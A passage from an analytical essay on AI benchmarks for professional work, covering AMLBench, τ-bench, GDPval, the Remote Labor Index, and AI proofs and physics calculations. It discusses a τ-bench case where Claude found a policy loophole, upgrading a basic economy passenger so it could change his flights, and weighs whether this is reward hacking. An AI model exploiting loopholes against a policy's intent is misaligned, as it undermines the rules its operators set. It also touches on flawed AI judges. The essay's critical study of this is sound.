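Even studies that use confirmed cases don't always score the AI's decisions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) used 20 alerts about confirmed money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. It graded three LLMs from 1 to 5 on how accurate, plausible, complete and usable their explanations of the alerts were. Some explanations exaggerated a figure tenfold, so the grading was worth doing. But all 20 customers were mules, so the test couldn't show whether an LLM would have cleared an innocent customer.

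*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to scoring AI on confirmed crimes. It used 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025, including the theft from the Bybit exchange. An AI agent starts with a few known transfers, searches the public transaction records, and submits every transfer it identifies as part of the case.

On average, 81% of the transfers that GPT-6 Astra submitted were on the answer key, and it found 60% of the transfers on the key. In the three largest cases, it found less than 2%. The key for Bybit contains about 200,000 transfers. The agent submitted 2,085 before stopping, and 94% of those were correct. A bank could trust most of the transfers on that list, but the list would be far from complete.

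The crimes were real, but earlier researchers had decided which transfers were part of them, and some of their choices are debatable. In one case the agent saw 193 transfers that were in the answer key and left them out, but 192 of them had moved no money, so an investigator might well have done the same.

The agent also had an easier start than a bank's analyst, because it was told that a crime had occurred and where to begin. Fu and colleagues tested how well it traces stolen money, but not whether it would detect the theft. They also didn't test human investigators.

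### Agents that follow a company's policy

Much of the work companies want to give AI agents involves following the company's own rules. The best-known test of this is *τ-bench* (2024), in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent receives a written policy, talks to a customer played by another model, and can change the company's records, for example by cancelling an order. Each task is meant to have only one outcome under the policy. The agent fails if the records don't match that outcome at the end.

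The original τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to take actions, as in real technical support. Researchers were still using τ²-bench in October 2026, for instance in *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026).

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this kind of scoring because it avoids subjective grading. But the scoring is fair only if the task writers thought of every way to complete the task that the policy allows.

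One airline task apparently didn't account for a solution that its policy allowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, describes a distressed customer who wanted to postpone his flights by two days. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights like his, so the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse. Claude noticed that the policy lets even basic economy passengers change cabin. It upgraded him first, then changed his flights, which the policy allows for the higher cabin. The benchmark counted this as a failure.

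Anthropic calls the solution insightful and legitimate. The policy permits both steps, the customer gets the flight he needs, and he pays the airline for the upgrade. The cabin rule names basic economy, so the airline evidently meant to sell upgrades to these passengers. If this reading is right, the model lost credit for good judgment and looked less competent than it was.

But the workaround may defeat the purpose of the restriction. Suppose a basic ticket costs $100 and a changeable one costs $140. Under the restriction, a traveller who wants flexibility has to pay $140. If she can instead upgrade later for $40, and has a one-in-ten chance of changing her plans, she pays $104 on average. Once travellers learned this, few would pay for flexibility in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that in other settings, finding a clever way around an intended limit could count as "reward hacking", or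 gaming a rule.

I find Anthropic's reading more persuasive for this customer, since he paid for what he got. But an airline could reasonably prefer the stricter score. A human agent who finds a loophole might use it for a few customers, whereas an AI system could offer it to all of them on the same day, before the airline has decided whether to allow it.

The same kind of cleverness would be much worse in a bank. A customer with $15,000 in cash could stay below the threshold for a currency transaction report by depositing half today and half tomorrow, but splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime in the United States. A bank would want an agent that never suggests this, even if it sometimes refuses a harmless request as a result.

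A high score on τ²-bench is therefore decent evidence that an agent will do what the policy's writers expected. It is much weaker evidence of good judgment, and a single anecdote can't show how often the scoring penalizes good judgment. A better test could give credit to an agent that found the workaround and asked a supervisor before using it.

### Scoring against confirmed violations

None of these studies compares AI and human analysts on ordinary bank alerts whose true outcomes are known. A bank could do this by giving the same five-year-old alert files to models and to analysts who don't know what happened next, then checking their decisions against later convictions.

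Convictions alone would be a poor standard for scoring decisions, because they leave out every launderer who got away. The bank would also have to reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts its analysts had cleared. If one cleared alert in 1,000 involved a real crime, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three such alerts, so several banks would probably have to pool their cases.

They would also need law enforcement agencies to record which reports led to results and tell the banks. In March 2025 the IRS announced a program to give banks this kind of feedback, but it covers only the IRS's own cases.

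## Occupations with and without written rules

Medicine, insurance and compliance all have plenty of written rules, so tests within those fields can't show how AI does where rules are scarce, but comparisons with other occupations can. If codification inflates AI's scores, AI should compare best with professionals in rule-bound jobs, and its lead should shrink or disappear in jobs that rely more on judgment.

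The broadest data for testing this prediction come from GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists compliance officers, registered nurses and pharmacists among these occupations, but also film editors, sales managers and recreation workers.

### How professionals compare the work

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and completed tasks based on their own jobs. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the human's work and the model's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each of OpenAI's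 220 public tasks, and three graders judged each attempt.

A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated its work as good as or better than the human's. This is a little generous to the model because ties count as wins. If graders called one comparison in five a tie and split the rest evenly, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%.

This method suits a test of the prediction because the score compares AI with experts and doesn't depend on matching a guideline. But graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some could probably tell which work came from a model, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Their preferences also don't measure outcomes, because no patient received the care plans.

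### Clerks, pharmacists and film editors

In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% overall, the highest of seven models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* lists the model's two highest and three lowest scores by occupation.

| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good |
|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 76% |
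| Industrial engineers | 17% |
| Film and video editors | 17% |
| Audio and video technicians | 2% |

These figures seem to fit the prediction, because clerks work from price lists, rental terms and stock procedures, while film editors have no manual for how to cut a film. Other occupations fit it badly. Gizmodo reports that the models also did particularly well on the work of sales managers and software developers, who have few rules for what to decide or write, but struggled with the work of pharmacists and financial managers, who have many.

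Compliance officers and registered nurses were not among those extremes, so Claude Opus 4.1 must have scored between 17% and 76% on their work. If written rules were the main influence on the scores, both occupations should be near the top of that range. GDPval's government sector includes compliance officers, but also recreation workers and social workers, so the strongest models coming close to matching professionals in that sector doesn't show that rules helped.

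Each occupation also has only five public tasks, so a model that went from losing every comparison on one task to winning every comparison would gain 20 points for that occupation. The gap between rental clerks and film editors is too large to dismiss because of the small number of tasks, but most smaller gaps mean little.

Overall scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports a score of 84.9% for that model, which limits how much codification can matter to its score. Even if half the occupations were highly codified and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all of them, it would still have scored about 70% on the less codified half. Graders would therefore usually have judged its work there to be at least as good as the professionals'.

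### File formats, task length and complete briefs

The technicians' 2% probably has little to do with rules, since Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't take in audio or video files directly. Its results also varied with the format of ordinary documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 45% to 48% of the time when the work was a spreadsheet, PDF or set of slides, but only 14% when it was plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was especially good at layout, which may have impressed graders whatever the content. They also note that the text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the effect of format is hard to separate from that of the job.

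Task length causes a similar problem. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer. If a rental clerk's tasks are mostly short and an engineer's mostly long, models would score higher on the clerk's tasks even if rules made no difference. Adjusting for length would be difficult because estimates of it vary so much. Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of five hours for the public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, gives 2.34 hours.

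The most serious problem for the prediction is that GDPval's requests are so complete. A 2026 poster by the same researchers, also called *GDPval*, reproduces a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure for booking guest accommodation. The request comes with a document listing the steps, screenshots and instructions about the format. It therefore supplies all the rules the task needs, even though a concierge's job has few formal rules.

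A request like this works as a small protocol, so GDPval may make all 44 occupations look more codified than they are. GDPval also leaves out tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to people. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach, and acknowledges that most jobs involve more than a written list of tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* interprets the occupation results in much the same way. The models did well when a request contained all the context, and seemed to do worse in jobs that require inferring what is left unsaid.

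Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

This experiment is better evidence about codification than the comparison of occupations, because the job stays the same and only the written instructions change. It only partly supports the prediction, because the researchers report new work from GPT-5 but not from the professionals. People would probably also do worse with half the instructions, though in a real office they could ask for the rest.

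GDPval could also hide a weakness in the jobs where mistakes are most dangerous, because a clumsy spreadsheet and a harmful care plan both count as one loss. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, roughly one in 50 pieces of its work would have been catastrophic, a rate that would be a much bigger problem in a nurse than in a rental clerk.

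### Work that a client would accept

AI looks far less competent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a paying client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

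*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and the best agent at the time succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the projects, but its work was at least as good as the professionals' in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Few written rules govern the design of a ring or an animated advertisement, so this gap might look like strong support for the prediction.

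A better explanation is that the projects need different skills. Many require an agent to operate professional software for 3D modelling, video or sound, which is still difficult for AI. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A detailed rulebook for bathroom design wouldn't have solved that problem.

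Within the index, AI doesn't consistently do better on codified work either. The Center for AI Safety says that current models can finish some digital art in minutes but still can't transcribe music. Transcription is the more codified task, since musical notation has strict rules and digital art has hardly any.

Agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, whereas in GDPval it fell. Task length may therefore matter less in itself than the kinds of work that happen to be long in each test.

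### Theorems and physics calculations

The clearest evidence that AI's ability doesn't depend on protocols comes from mathematics, because no manual explains how to prove a theorem that has defeated mathematicians for generations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude, and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

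Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists other important open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal expertise in mathematics.

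Chandra and colleagues tested AI on 50 unpublished physics calculations, which they collected from experts in fields ranging from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

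These calculations are a weaker counterexample than the theorems. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. One problem is to do a calculation in four dimensions that an earlier paper did in five. No protocol gives the answer, but the literature contains much of the method. Astra seems to have memorized a good deal of it, since it still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access.

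The model's one failure was on a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Solving the problem meant stretching the usual meaning of the question's terms, which makes it somewhat like an off-protocol case. But no other model solved it either, and one problem isn't enough to show a pattern.

### Whether an answer can be checked

Mathematicians have no protocol for finding a proof, but they can check one with near certainty. Doctors often have a guideline to follow but no sure way to tell whether another treatment would have worked better. AI's success in mathematics therefore can't show that it would do equally well in medical cases without a protocol.

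It does suggest another explanation for where AI does well, which is that the tasks are checkable. Here, a task is checkable if someone can easily and reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one without already knowing the right one. The table gives examples of how checkability differs from codification.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Written procedure** | Calculating an insurance payment once the facts are agreed | Treating heart failure by a guideline |
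| **No written procedure** | Proving an open theorem | Editing a film |

AI should do best on the tasks in the top row if codification explains its strengths, and on those in the left column if checkability does.

Checking helps partly because an AI system's failed attempts do little harm if a check can reject them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and a proof checker will pick it out. A model with a 1% chance of finding the best treatment for an unusual patient gains almost nothing from 500 attempts, because nobody can tell which of the 500 plans is the good one. Developers can also train a model by rewarding answers that pass a reliable check.

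Several results fit this explanation better than they fit codification. AI has proved theorems that no procedure could have produced, while GPT-5 followed only 63% of the recommendations in a test of medical guidelines. AI did well on software development, where programmers can test code by running it. It has beaten physicians most convincingly at diagnosis, which a later test can often confirm, and much less convincingly at treatment. In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues write that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough, despite their skill at calculation. In their experience, agents have poor taste in problems and don't easily switch to a more promising one when they get stuck. Nobody can quickly check whether a problem is worth solving. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions.

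But checkability doesn't fully explain AI's progress. No computer can verify a sales forecast or a care plan, and GDPval's graders often disagreed about which work was better. Yet the scores of OpenAI's models on GDPval rose from 12.4% with GPT-4o to 84.9% with GPT-5.5. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found broad and continuous improvement when experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks. The study included only tasks that an LLM could plausibly attempt, but progress should still have been much patchier if it depended entirely on reliable checks.

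Checkability therefore probably predicts AI's performance better than codification does, but the evidence is weak, consisting mostly of a few striking examples that people noticed after the results were in. Successful proofs get more attention than failed attempts, and AI companies have worked hard on mathematics and programming, which could explain some of the success. There is also no common scale for comparing a proof with a treatment plan. A proper test would have independent judges rate several hundred tasks for codification and checkability before anyone saw how AI and professionals did on them.

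The two explanations also overlap, because a written rule can serve as the check. This works well only if the rule is a good guide to the result people want. A poor check can overstate how well AI performs. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it overrated newer ones, giving GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge had trouble operating the software needed to inspect the work, so it could miss a fault like the misshapen model behind the attractive bathroom picture.

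A guideline could mislead developers in the same way. If they reward a model for matching the heart-failure guideline, it will get better at treating the patients the guideline fits. But it will also learn to raise the furosemide dose of patients like the 87-year-old woman, and doing so will raise its score.
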